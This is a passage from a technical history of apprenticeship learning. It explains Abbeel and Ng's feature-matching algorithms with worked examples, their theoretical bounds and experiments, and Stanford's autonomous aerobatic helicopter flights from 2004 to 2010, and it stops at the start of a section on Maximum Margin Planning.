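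When the algorithm stops, no weights make the expert outperform every policy on the list by more than ε. So whatever the true reward is, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert. Which one depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know.

Abbeel and Ng offered two solutions. The designer can test the listed policies and pick one that performs acceptably, or the learner can mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. A mixture's feature expectations are the average of its policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of choosing each policy. Some mixture of the listed policies has feature expectations within ε of μ_E, and a second quadratic program finds it. By the earlier bound, this mixture performs within ε of the expert under every reward. With k features, a mixture of k + 1 policies is always enough.

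### The projection algorithm

The second version needs no quadratic program to guess the weights. It keeps track of a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and moves it toward the expert:

1. Set the weights to w = μ_E − μ̄. If their length is at most ε, stop.
2. Find an optimal policy for the reward with these weights, and compute its feature expectations μ.
3. Move μ̄ along the straight line toward μ, to the point on the line nearest to μ_E. Return to step 1.

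The fraction of the way that μ̄ moves is

λ = (μ − μ̄) · (μ_E − μ̄) / (μ − μ̄) · (μ − μ̄)

The guessed reward is positive for features the mixture has too little of and negative for those it has too much of.

Suppose a truck has to choose the verge, the right lane or the middle lane at the start of each trip and stay there. One feature is 1 when the truck is in the right lane and 0 otherwise, and a second does the same for the middle lane. Multiplying the feature expectations by 1 − γ turns them into shares of driving time, so the verge policy is at (0, 0), the right-lane policy at (1, 0) and the middle-lane policy at (0, 1). The expert takes the right lane on 60 percent of trips, the middle lane on 30 percent and the verge on 10 percent, which puts the expert at (0.6, 0.3). The learner starts with the verge policy.

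| Round | Current mixture | Distance to expert | Guessed weights | Best policy for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.671 | (0.6, 0.3) | right lane |
| 2 | (0.6, 0) | 0.300 | (0, 0.3) | middle lane |
| 3 | (0.468, 0.221) | 0.154 | (0.132, 0.079) | right lane |

In the first round, the guessed reward is 0.6 for the right lane, 0.3 for the middle lane and zero for the verge, so the best policy always takes the right lane. The point nearest to the expert on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) is (0.6, 0), a mixture that takes the right lane on 60 percent of trips and the verge on the rest. This matches the expert's share for the right lane, so the second guessed reward is zero for that lane, and the best policy switches to the middle lane. Moving a fraction λ = 0.3/1.36 ≈ 0.22 of the way toward (0, 1) then reduces the right lane's share below the expert's, so the third guessed reward is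 positive for both lanes again.

The guesses contradict one another, and none of them is the expert's reward. Only zero weights could be, because any other weights make at least one of the three lanes better than the expert's mixture of them. Ng and Russell's first algorithm required the expert to be optimal, which here would leave only the uninformative zero reward. The projection algorithm still gets steadily closer to the expert.

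The max-margin version has the same distances in its first two rounds. Once all three policies are on its list, it can reproduce the expert's proportions exactly, and the distance drops to zero. The projection version moves along only one line at a time. In the third round, the verge still makes up 31 percent of its mixture, and its next distance is 0.124. It can reduce the verge's share only by adding more of the other policies.

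In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) recognized that the projection version is essentially an optimization method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. They added "away steps", which take weight directly off a policy that no longer helps, such as the verge in this example. With these steps, each further halving of the distance takes roughly the same number of rounds. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) identified the max-margin version as another variant of the Frank–Wolfe method, which also has a faster guaranteed rate than the projection version.

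### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after a limited number of rounds. The argument assumes that some mixture of the learner's policies can match the expert. The optimal policy for the guessed weights then scores at least as well as the expert, so it lies at least as far from μ̄ in the direction of the weights. The line from μ̄ to this policy must therefore pass closer to the expert than μ̄ is. As long as the distance is more than ε, each round multiplies it by at most

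√k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²)

The starting distance is at most √k/(1 − γ), and the number of rounds needed is therefore at most of the order of

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) )

The second theorem allows for the fact that the learner has to estimate the expert's feature expectations from recordings. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's value falls short of the expert's by no more than ε if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

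m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Half of the tolerance covers errors in estimating μ_E, and the other half covers the distance that remains when the algorithm stops. The number of states doesn't appear in either formula, so a learner in a large world needs no more demonstrations than one in a small world with the same features.

The guaranteed numbers of demonstrations and rounds are nevertheless very large. The driving simulator had 15 features. If γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so a tolerance of 10 percent means ε = 10. With δ = 0.1, the formula gives 3,000 × log 300, or about 17,100 demonstrations. If each lasted two minutes, the expert would have to drive for 570 hours. The bound on the distance also allows for about 11,000 rounds, because each round is guaranteed to reduce the distance by only 0.03 percent. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments used a single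 two-minute demonstration per driving style and 30 rounds.

The theorem gives a number of demonstrations that is always enough, which can be far more than a particular task needs. It also treats a whole run as one observation of each feature, although a driver who overtakes traffic for two minutes shows the same preferences repeatedly. Still, one demonstration is so far below the guaranteed number that the theorem provides no support for the driving results.

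Later analysis narrowed the gap somewhat. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a bound for their own algorithm without the leading factor of k, and believed that the same reasoning applied to the projection algorithm. Their formula still requires about 10,000 demonstrations for 15 features, but for 64 features it requires about 13,000, compared with about 92,000 under the original bound. The dependence on the tolerance ε is harder to reduce. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, showed that a learner that sees only the expert's features needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, so halving the tolerance quadruples the requirement.

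### The grid experiment

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithms on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where each move had a 30 percent chance of being replaced by a random one. They divided the grid into 64 blocks of 16 by 16 squares and used one feature per block. Each block had a 10 percent chance of carrying a reward of random size, and the expert followed the optimal policy for these rewards. With γ = 0.99, the agent's effective planning horizon was about the width of the grid.

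Given the expert's exact feature expectations, the two versions approached them at similar rates, with the projection version slightly ahead. (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that the max-margin version was faster, but the original report has it the other way round.)

The second test measured how many recorded runs of the expert the learner needs. Abbeel and Ng compared feature matching with three forms of behavioral cloning. One repeated the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each block, either choosing each action as often as the expert did there or always choosing the expert's most common one. With few runs, the block rules did better than the square-by-square copy, but they could never perform as well as the expert because the best action differs between squares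 of the same block. Feature matching came close to the expert after a few runs, far fewer than the other methods needed. It needed fewer still when Abbeel and Ng told it in advance which blocks had rewards.

This is because a copied policy for this grid has to specify an action in each of 16,384 squares, while the reward consists of 64 numbers, most of them zero. But the comparison favors feature matching in several ways. The learner could plan with an exact model of the grid, which behavioral cloning doesn't use. The true reward was exactly linear in the features. Abbeel and Ng also scored their method by the best policy on its list, and identifying that policy requires the true reward, which a real user wouldn't have.

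### Five ways to drive

For the second experiment, Abbeel and Ng built a simulator of a three-lane highway. The car travels at a constant 25 meters per second (56 mph), faster than all other traffic. It can steer into any lane or onto the verge on either side, and since it can't brake, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash.

One of the two drove for two minutes in each of five styles, giving 1,200 samples per style at ten samples per second. The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and preferred lanes farther to the right. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. In the third style, the driver kept to the right lane but left the road to avoid cars in that lane. In the fourth, the driver stayed on the right verge and came back onto the road to hit them. In the fifth, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, running into any in the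 way.

The deliberate collisions were a useful test of whether the method learned from the demonstration. A method with good driving built in could have reproduced the nice style without learning anything, but it would have failed on the nasty one.

| Style | Time in collision: expert | Time in collision: learner | Time in right lane: expert | Time in right lane: learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
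| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | 59.8% | 60.4% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% | 57.6% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0% | 0% | 70.6% | 74.5% | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | 29.1% | 26.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.009 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the learner reproduced the style in every case. The collision figures support this, but some other features matched less closely. In the nasty style, the expert spent 46.7 percent of the time in the middle lane, while the learner spent 32.0 percent. If the expert's reward had been for time in the middle lane, the learner would have received about a third less than the expert. Nobody can say how much this difference matters, because the demonstrator was acting out a style and there was no true reward by which to measure the learner's performance.

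The theory doesn't guarantee that the weights that produced the chosen policy mean anything, but they are informative here. The last two experts in the table spent the same share of their time in collision, one on purpose and the other out of indifference. For the first, collisions have the largest of the six weights that Abbeel and Ng published. For the second, the weight on collisions is about 1 percent of the weight on the middle lane. But the second driver's weights also include −0.51 for the right lane and −0.28 for the left, although the instructions for that style didn't make either lane worse than the other.

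### Mixtures and selection by inspection

The guarantee that holds for every reward applies to the mixture, which can behave in ways the expert never would. Suppose an expert always drives at 50 mph and speed is one of the features. A learner that drives at 30 on half its trips and at 70 on the other half has the same average speed. If the reward is linear in speed, the two are equally good by that measure, although most passengers would not consider them so. Adding squared speed as a feature would distinguish the two, but the designer has to think of including it.

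The random choice at the start of each run is easier to remove. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved that every mixture has an equivalent single policy, which in each state takes each action in the same proportion as the mixture does. In the two-state world, suppose the mixture is split equally between always staying in L and going straight to R. Starting from L, the first policy chooses "stay" for 10 discounted steps, and the second chooses "switch" once. The equivalent policy therefore stays in L with probability 10/11 at each step and otherwise switches. Its feature expectations are 5.5 and 4.5, the same as the mixture's, but it can stay in L for several steps and then switch, which neither of the original policies does.

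Usually, many mixtures match the expert equally well. Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them, which led Ziebart and colleagues to the maximum-entropy method in 2008.

In the driving experiments, Abbeel and Ng avoided mixtures and picked one policy for each style by inspection. This is reasonable when a person can watch a video and recognize good driving, or a good imitation of bad driving. However, the theorem guarantees only that the list contains a good policy for any given reward, not that the designer can identify it. Choosing by inspection also brings back some of the human judgment that the method was meant to replace, so the figures in the table partly reflect how well Abbeel and Ng chose.

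### Features chosen by hand

The designer no longer has to choose the weights but still has to choose the features. Abbeel and Ng had mentioned not changing lanes too often among the things drivers care about, yet none of the simulator's 15 features records a lane change. A driver who weaves and one who changes lanes twice could have the same feature expectations, and matching them would not favor the calmer style.

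Abbeel and Ng left automatic feature construction as an open problem. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Levine, Popović and Koltun proposed a method that starts from a large collection of simple components and joins the relevant ones with logical "and". An invented example is "in the left lane and close behind another car", which matters in a way that neither part does alone. They compared their method with Abbeel and Ng's on a stretch of simulated highway not used in training.

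Feature expectations depend on the environment, so the expert's totals on one highway are not a sensible target on another with different traffic. On the new highway, the learner has to reuse the weights and plan again, and the 2004 guarantee doesn't cover this. In the truck example, a learner that kept the weights from the second round would place no value on the right lane.

Reusing weights can still work in practice. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) inferred the trade-offs between several costs from a few demonstrations by a driver and used them to navigate a robotic car. According to Kathy Ge's lecture slides on Abbeel and Ng's work, the demonstrations were in one parking lot and the test in another, and the car learned "nice", "sloppy" and "don't mind reverse" styles. The Stanford group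 also used learning from demonstrations to fly helicopters through aerobatics.

### Copying the expert's faults

A learner that matches the expert's averages matches the bad ones too. If the nice driver had accidentally clipped another car for half a second, the recording would have shown 0.4 percent of the time in collision, and the algorithm would have aimed for 0.4 percent because it can't distinguish an accident from a preference. Syed and Schapire's main objection was that the guarantee keeps the learner from doing much better than the expert as well as much worse, so a learner trained on a poor expert does almost as badly as the expert. Their own algorithm can do better than the expert when the designer knows which features are good and which are bad.

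Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, went further in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. He argued that the method directly imitates the expert despite using reward functions, will never outperform the expert, and reproduces every quirk that a linear function of the features can measure.

This is true of the mixture but not of every policy on the list. If the truck's expert cared only about being in the right lane, a policy that always stays there would score 1 and the expert 0.6. Abbeel and Ng accordingly described their results as comparable to or better than the expert's performance. But the algorithm can't identify which policy is better than the expert, and a designer who picks the one that looks most like the expert will probably reject it.

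The 2004 proofs assume that the learner can do everything the expert does. Christiano also described what can go wrong when it can't. In his example, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner is unable to do. The algorithm then rewards collecting stars because that distinguishes the person from the learner. As a result, the learner may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have scored as many as the person.

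The algorithm minimizes straight-line distance from the expert, so it counts a shortfall in stars as much as an equal shortfall in points. Suppose the expert is at 0.8 for points and 1 for stars, and the learner can reach either (0.8, 0) or (0.3, 0.6). The first is at a distance of 1 from the expert and the second at 0.64, so the algorithm favors the second almost exclusively, although it gives up more than half of the points. Weighting shortfalls equally does no harm when the learner can match the expert, because they all go to zero. When it can't, the scale on which the designer happened to measure the features determines which ones the learner sacrifices.

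## 2004 to 2010: Stanford's aerobatic helicopters

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 experiments used simulated cars, which could crash without damage. Over the following years, they and their colleagues at Stanford used apprenticeship learning to teach aerobatics to real model helicopters, about 1.4 meters long. They used expert pilots' flights to learn how a helicopter responds to its controls, how to weigh one kind of error against another and, from 2007, which paths to fly. Of the three, inferring the weights was closest to what the 2004 algorithm does, and it worked least well.

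### Why helicopters are hard to control

Garett Oku, the project's pilot from late 2006, said in Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* that a helicopter "always wants to just tip over and crash." A basic description of its state takes 12 numbers, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation, but the pilot has only four controls. One tilts the helicopter forward or back, one tilts it left or right, one turns it about its vertical axis, and one sets the thrust of the main rotor. The main rotor pushes only along its own axis, so the helicopter has to tilt to move sideways, and it can't push itself up while it is on its side in the middle of a roll.

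The 12 numbers also leave out the airflow that the rotor creates around the helicopter, which affects how the helicopter moves next. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) states that no textbook model accurately predicts a helicopter's behavior from its dimensions and specifications, so engineers have to learn at least part of the dynamics from flight data.

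Several groups had already built autonomous helicopters that could hover or fly slowly while roughly upright. Gavrilets and colleagues at MIT had flown three aerobatic maneuvers, including a roll in forward flight. They recorded a pilot and worked out by hand the sequence of rotation rates and velocities for the helicopter to follow. A Stanford helicopter hovered upside down in December 2003, according to the university's list of the project's flights.

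### Flying, refitting the model and flying again

Most early inverse methods assumed known dynamics, which the Stanford group didn't have. The leading algorithms for learning unknown dynamics, such as Kearns and Singh's E³, visit states where the current model is poor until the model is accurate everywhere the agent can go. For a helicopter, some of those states lead to a crash. The group's first crash happened when a human pilot explored the limits of flight by moving the sticks through their extreme ranges. The strain made the rotor head disintegrate in mid-air.

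Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner with access to a teacher can do without deliberate exploration. Their procedure is simple:

1. Record the teacher performing the task.
2. Fit a model of the dynamics to all the data so far, and find the best policy for that model.
3. Try the policy on the real system. If it does about as well as the teacher, stop. Otherwise, add the new data and return to step 2.

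The proof relies on a result called the simulation lemma. Suppose a model's transition probabilities are within ε of the true ones, except for some states and actions that a policy has a probability of at most η of encountering. The policy's expected total reward in the model then differs from its real total by at most

H²εR + ηHR

where H is the number of steps and R is the largest reward per step. The model therefore only has to be accurate where the policy goes.

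With enough demonstrations, the model is accurate for the teacher's policy. The learner then chooses a new policy that scores at least as well as the teacher's in the model. If the new policy does clearly worse than the teacher's in reality, the model's score for it must have been too high, which means the policy often reaches states where the model is wrong. The failed attempt provides data from those states, so such failures can happen only a limited number of times before the model has no serious errors left.

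Abbeel and Ng showed that the required numbers of demonstrations and rounds grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, but these numbers are still too large to be of practical use. For a problem with 25 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, their formula gives more than 500 trillion demonstrations for a tolerance of about a tenth of the highest possible total and 90 percent confidence. In practice, the helicopters needed at most three rounds.

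The theorem also assumes that the true dynamics have the same mathematical form as the model. In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues called this "highly unlikely" for their helicopter, although the procedure had worked very well. The theorem does not rule out crashes either, because a policy that performs well in an inaccurate model can still be dangerous. Abbeel and Ng argued only that policies meant to fly well tend to be gentler than policies meant to explore. They had flown many dozens of policies meant to fly well, and none had deliberately jerked the helicopter about as that pilot had.

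This procedure learns from demonstrations but does not use inverse reinforcement learning, because the reward function is given. It uses the teacher's flights as evidence of how the helicopter works, regardless of what the teacher was trying to do. Even bad demonstrations are enough if they pass through the states that a good policy would visit.

### The flips, rolls and funnels of 2006

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2007) describes four new maneuvers that the group's helicopter flew in November 2006. In a flip, the helicopter turns head over heels on the spot, and in a roll, it turns over sideways. In the two funnels, it flies sideways in a circle, steeply tilted, with its tail pointing at the center in one and its nose in the other.

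The dynamics model predicted accelerations from the current velocities, rotation rates and controls. For the roll rate p, for example, it had the form

change in p = B × p + C × (sideways stick) + D + noise

where B describes how quickly a roll dies down, C how strongly the stick acts, and D a constant offset. Linear regression on the flight data gave the values of these coefficients.

The group measured all these quantities relative to the helicopter's own body. The forces on a helicopter are then the same whichever way up it is, apart from gravity, whose effect is easy to calculate. A model learned from upright flight can therefore be used for inverted flight, which helped because the sensors were much less accurate upside down. Five minutes of upright flying, with the pilot moving each control back and forth at various frequencies, were enough for the flips and rolls. The first controllers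 for the funnels performed less well, and the group went through two rounds of flying and refitting.

To find a controller, Abbeel and colleagues used differential dynamic programming. If the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, as in the systems Kalman studied, a computer can find the best controller quickly. A helicopter's dynamics aren't linear, so the method repeats two steps:

1. Simulate the current controller, and approximate the dynamics near the resulting path with linear equations.
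2. Find the best controller for the approximate problem, and make it the current controller.

(In 2010, they noted that they had always used a slightly simpler relative of this method, called Gauss–Newton LQR.)

This procedure failed at first for the flips and rolls, because the group's hand-written target path was too far from anything the helicopter could fly for the linear approximations to hold. The group solved the problem by starting with a fictitious helicopter that moved to the target almost automatically, then gradually changing its dynamics to match the real helicopter's.

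The reward function's 24 features were the squared errors in the helicopter's state relative to the target path, the squared control inputs, the squared changes in those inputs from one moment to the next, and the squares of the accumulated errors. The weights on these features matter a great deal. In a crosswind, for example, too much weight on staying level lets the helicopter drift away, while too much weight on position may make it tilt dangerously far.

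Aerobatic flight was a natural use for the 2004 feature-matching algorithm. The Stanford group recorded a pilot's flight and ran the algorithm, but its intermediate reward weights were often unsafe to fly. The group therefore chose the weights by hand, comparing the helicopter's flight with the pilot's and adjusting those on the features that differed most. They described this as following "the philosophy, but not the strict formulation" of the algorithm.

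For the flip, the Stanford team spent about an hour choosing reward weights that let the helicopter flip indefinitely in simulation. The real helicopter oscillated with these weights, though it hadn't when the pilot flew it, so the team raised the penalty on changes in the controls. They used the same weights for the roll.

Abbeel and colleagues didn't explain why the algorithm's weights were unsafe, but the reason may have been that, as in the truck example, its intermediate weights only push the current mixture of policies toward the expert's averages. If a pilot strays farther from the target path than the current controller does, the algorithm can even assign a positive reward to straying. This can be a useful step in a simulation, but a policy based on that reward could crash a real helicopter.

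The hand-adjusted controllers flew the helicopter well. In the tail-in funnel, it completed twelve circuits with a 5-meter radius at 5.3 meters per second, with a typical position error of 1.5 meters. Expert pilots can maintain that accuracy for one or two circuits at most. The flips and rolls were reliable but less polished, and Abbeel and colleagues later rated them novice-level.

### Recovering the path the pilot intended

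Writing a target path by hand means specifying the helicopter's position, orientation and speed at every moment, so that the helicopter can fly the whole path. The group tried repeatedly to write one for the tic-toc but never succeeded. In this maneuver, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum.

In June 2007 the group flew flips and rolls based on a single demonstration by a pilot. A recorded demonstration gives a path that a helicopter has flown, but it includes all the mistakes of that flight. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) therefore combined several demonstrations in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*. They assumed that the pilot tries to fly the same ideal path each time and deviates from it in different ways.

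Averaging the recordings moment by moment doesn't recover that path. Suppose a pilot climbs to 10 meters and comes back down in two recordings, but starts climbing one second later in the second. The heights at one-second intervals are 0, 10, 0, 0 in the first recording and 0, 0, 10, 0 in the second. Their average is 0, 5, 5, 0, which peaks at only half the height of either flight. An average may also be physically impossible to fly.

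Coates and colleagues instead treated each recording as a noisy copy of a hidden path, stretched and compressed in time. Let z(t) be the state and controls at time t on the hidden path, and let y(j) be the jth moment of a recording. In simplified form, their model is

z(t + 1) = f(z(t)) + b(t) + noise

y(j) = z(τ(j)) + d(j) + noise

In the first equation, f is the rough dynamics model, and b(t) corrects for errors the model makes consistently at that point in the maneuver. This equation keeps the hidden path close to one a helicopter can fly. In the second, τ(j) is the point on the hidden path that the pilot had reached at moment j, and d(j) is a slowly changing drift in position. Drift needs its own term because a pilot who has wandered 3 meters to the left will probably still be there a moment later, so these errors don't average out like ordinary noise.

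The hidden path has about twice as many time steps as a recording. Between consecutive recorded moments, the pilot may advance one, two or three steps along it, which corresponds to flying at 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times the usual pace.

If the alignment were known, estimating the path would be a standard problem, and if the path were known, so would finding the alignment. Neither is known, so the algorithm alternates between them:

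1. Start with evenly spaced alignments and rough guesses at the amount of noise.
2. Estimate the hidden path with a Kalman smoother, which combines the recordings with the dynamics model.
3. Update the estimates of the noise.
4. Align each recording with the estimated path by dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition.
5. Update the probabilities of advancing one, two or three steps, and return to step 2 until the answers stop changing.

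Steps 2 and 3 are an instance of expectation-maximization, a general method that estimates hidden quantities and model parameters in turn.

The Kalman smoother gives more reliable information more weight. Suppose the dynamics model predicts a height of 10 meters with a variance of 1, and a recording shows 13 meters with a variance of 2. Weighting each height by the inverse of its variance gives an estimate of 11 meters. The smoother does this for all the quantities together and also uses information from later in the flight.

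Dynamic time warping finds the most probable alignment without trying them all. If M(j, t) is the best score for the recording up to moment j when that moment matches point t on the path, then

M(j, t) = log P(y(j) | z(t)) + max [log P(t | t′) + M(j − 1, t′)]

where t′ can be one, two or three steps before t. As in the Bellman equation, the solution to a long problem builds on the solution to a shorter one. This step treats the current estimate of the path as exact, so the procedure as a whole has no guarantee of improving the fit, but Coates and colleagues found that it worked very well.

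The recovered path can be better than any of the recordings. In the loops, it was rounder and more consistent than the pilot's own flying, although the algorithm had not been given the rule that loops should be round. Feature matching copies the expert's average, including the faults, but this method treats a lapse in one recording out of five mostly as noise. It cannot distinguish a mistake the pilot makes every time from what the pilot intended.

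The group also gave the algorithm advice about how the maneuvers should look. They specified that the helicopter should stay in one place during flips, rolls and tic-tocs, and that certain airshow maneuvers, such as loops, should lie in a vertical plane. The algorithm treated each piece of advice as another noisy measurement, since no helicopter can flip perfectly on the spot. This worked well for correcting the pilot's habits, but it meant that part of the target came from the designers' description of the task.

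### From a path to a controller

Abbeel and colleagues described the full method in 2010. They first collected 20 minutes of flight data to build a rough dynamics model, which they could reuse for every maneuver. The pilot then demonstrated a new maneuver about ten times, and the group kept the best recordings, typically about five. Teaching the helicopter a new maneuver took less than an hour.

The rough model was too inaccurate for aggressive aerobatics. Its predictions of vertical acceleration were sometimes wrong by as much as 3 g, three times the acceleration of gravity, probably in large part because it ignored the airflow. The aligned recordings provided a way around this. At the same point in the same maneuver, the air around the helicopter should be in roughly the same condition each time, so a model fitted to that point doesn't have to represent the air explicitly. For each time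 t on the path, the group fitted a separate model in which data from time t′ had the weight

exp(−(t − t′)² / σ²)

With σ equal to one second, data from one second away count 37 percent as much as data from time t, and data from two seconds away count 2 percent. The weights depend only on time, so the group could calculate all the models before takeoff. This was essential because the controller used them about 52,000 times per second.

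The reward penalized departures from the recovered path, from the controls recovered with it, and from the planned changes in those controls. A computer on the ground first found a controller for the whole maneuver. During the flight, it solved the problem again 20 times per second, each time starting from the helicopter's actual state and covering the next two seconds. It used the earlier solution to estimate the penalties after that. Engineers call this method receding-horizon control.

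On a calm day, the helicopter could complete an airshow without replanning, though with higher cost-function values than with replanning. In winds of about 20 mph, it could perform some maneuvers only with replanning. During one tic-toc, the wind pushed the helicopter so far off course that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back.

As in the 2005 procedure, the group also added data from the helicopter's own flights to the models. The helicopter's typical position error fell from 3.29 meters on its first attempt at an airshow to 1.75 meters after the models included this data.

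### Airshows and the comparison with the pilot

With the new method, the helicopter flew a tic-toc successfully on its first attempt. Two complete airshows followed, in November 2007 and June 2008. In the second, the helicopter flew 14 maneuvers in a row, including sideways flips, an inverted tail-slide and a fast backward funnel called a hurricane. It had no pause between maneuvers in which to recover. Eric Feron, who had worked on autonomous helicopters at MIT, told Live Science that the range of maneuvers was by far the largest in the field.

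Coates and colleagues compared the new controller with their 2006 controller. During in-place rolls, the helicopter's position varied with a standard deviation of about 2.3 meters under the new controller and about 4.6 meters under the old one. The new controller also used less thrust, and the results for flips were similar.

The evidence that the helicopter flew better than the pilot who taught it is less precise. Abbeel and colleagues plotted its flights alongside three of the pilot's demonstrations for each task and found that the helicopter usually followed the target path more consistently. But the controller was designed to follow that path, and the pilot had never seen it. More persuasively, the pilot agreed that the helicopter flew better than he had in his demonstrations, though he was a member of the team, and there was no panel of judges or score that both he and the controller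 were trying to maximize.

### Landing without an engine

In 2008, the group also taught the helicopter autorotation, an emergency landing without engine power. As the helicopter descends, air flowing up through the rotor keeps it spinning. Near the ground, the pilot pitches the nose up to slow down, a step called the flare, and then uses the remaining rotor speed to land softly.

For the glide, the group chose a rotor speed of 1,150 revolutions per minute, a forward speed of 8 meters per second and a descent rate of 5 meters per second, all typical of the pilot's descents. The flare began 9 meters above the ground. The group used the pilot's best flare as the target path, slowing it down so that it ended with no horizontal speed.

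The Stanford researchers changed the demonstration because the pilot and the computer had different strengths. The pilot was better at judging height, so he preferred to come in fast and convert that speed into rotor speed at the right moment. The computer was better at measuring rotor speed and could maintain it during the glide, so a slower approach was safer for it. The helicopter made 25 autorotation landings, all gentle and without damage.

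### Chaos from demonstrations of flips

In the maneuver called chaos, the helicopter flips repeatedly in place while spinning about its vertical axis at more than 300 degrees per second. Many pilots consider it the hardest maneuver. The helicopter learned it from demonstrations of ordinary flips.

The spin made the dynamics too unpredictable for the usual method, so the group separated the spin from the rest of the motion. They removed the direction of the nose from both the dynamics model and the reward, so the controller only had to move the disk swept out by the rotor. The disk can follow the same path in the chaos maneuver as in ordinary flips, so the group had the helicopter follow the flip path while spinning at 320 degrees per second.

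The controls stayed fixed for a twentieth of a second at a time, while the helicopter turned 16 degrees, so a command to tilt it in one direction gradually began to tilt it in another. The controller compensated by rotating each command by half that angle, 8 degrees, in the opposite direction.

The chaos maneuver is a good example of a learned goal carrying over to a new task, but the engineers, not the algorithm, determined which part of the goal would carry over. They decided that the path of the rotor disk mattered, regardless of the direction of the nose.

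### How much of it was inverse reinforcement learning

In every case, the group learned the dynamics from flight data. They obtained the two parts of the reward function, the target path and the weights on departures from it, in different ways:

| Flights | Target path | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Flips, rolls and funnels, 2006 | Written by hand | Set by hand, partly by comparison with the pilot |
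| Tic-tocs and airshows, from 2007 | Inferred from several demonstrations, with advice | Many choices worked |
| Autorotation, 2008 | Based on the pilot's glides and best flare | Penalties on chosen errors |
| Chaos, from 2007 | Taken from flips, with a chosen spin rate | Direction of the nose ignored |

Whether the later work counts as inverse reinforcement learning depends on the definition. In 2008, Coates and colleagues distinguished their method, which extracts a trajectory, from inverse reinforcement learning, which extracts a reward function. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published in 2009 with the group's article in *Communications of the ACM*, counted the work as inverse reinforcement learning. It treated the desirable path and the penalties for leaving it as the pilot's reward function, implicit in the pilot's behavior and its variability. The article itself, *Apprenticeship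 Learning for Helicopter Control*, likewise says the demonstrations helped the group choose both target trajectories and reward parameters.

A target path with penalties is a reward function, but inferring a reward of this form is a much narrower problem than the one Russell posed. The group avoided most of the reward ambiguity by assuming that the pilot wanted to follow a single path. Atkeson and Schaal had made a similar assumption, with only one demonstration, when their robot arm swung up a pendulum. The reward the Stanford group inferred describes precisely how the pilot wanted the helicopter to move, but does not explain the pilot's reasons for flying that way.

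The reward weights mattered less than they had in 2006. Abbeel and colleagues reported that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked well, probably because the helicopter could fly the recovered path almost exactly. If the errors stay small, the controller rarely has to sacrifice one goal for another. This would explain why the project succeeded so well after its attempt to infer the weights had failed.

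Despite that failure, inferring weights can work for real vehicles, as Abbeel and colleagues showed with their parking-lot car. Later methods also suited continuous systems better. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) used a local approximation of the reward, so the demonstrations only had to be better than similar alternatives rather than the best possible.

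The flights are stronger evidence for learning from demonstration in the broader sense. Combining a goal with a model of the dynamics let the helicopter recover from gusts that were not in the recordings. *Technical Perspective* faulted earlier autopilots, which copied a pilot's actions, on this point. But the Stanford group reported no flights with a copied policy, so we don't know how large the advantage was on their helicopter. The recordings also included the pilot's control inputs, the pilot made special test movements to reveal the dynamics, and the group selected the recordings and supplied advice. Live Science therefore overstated the result when it said the helicopter learned "just by watching."

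The method also assumes that the task is to follow a known path. For longer missions, Abbeel and colleagues proposed building a library of short maneuvers and using a separate planner to put them in order. The planner would need its own reward function for choosing where to fly, which demonstrations of flips and loops don't provide.

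## 2006 to 2009: Learning costs for robot planners and improving on the expert

A robot planning a route across open country needs a cost for crossing each kind of ground. Its perception software measures properties such as slope, color and vegetation, a formula turns these measurements into a map of costs, and its planner finds the path with the lowest total cost. Engineers usually wrote the formula themselves and adjusted it until the robot drove sensibly. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) proposed learning it from routes drawn by a person.

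A teacher draws routes on several maps, with different starting points and goals, and the robot must then plan a single path on a new map. The 2004 feature-matching algorithm doesn't suit this task well because it matches feature totals in one environment and may return a mixture of policies. Ratliff and colleagues therefore looked for costs that make the planner's best path resemble the teacher's, without assuming that the teacher was minimizing those costs.

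### A margin that grows with the difference

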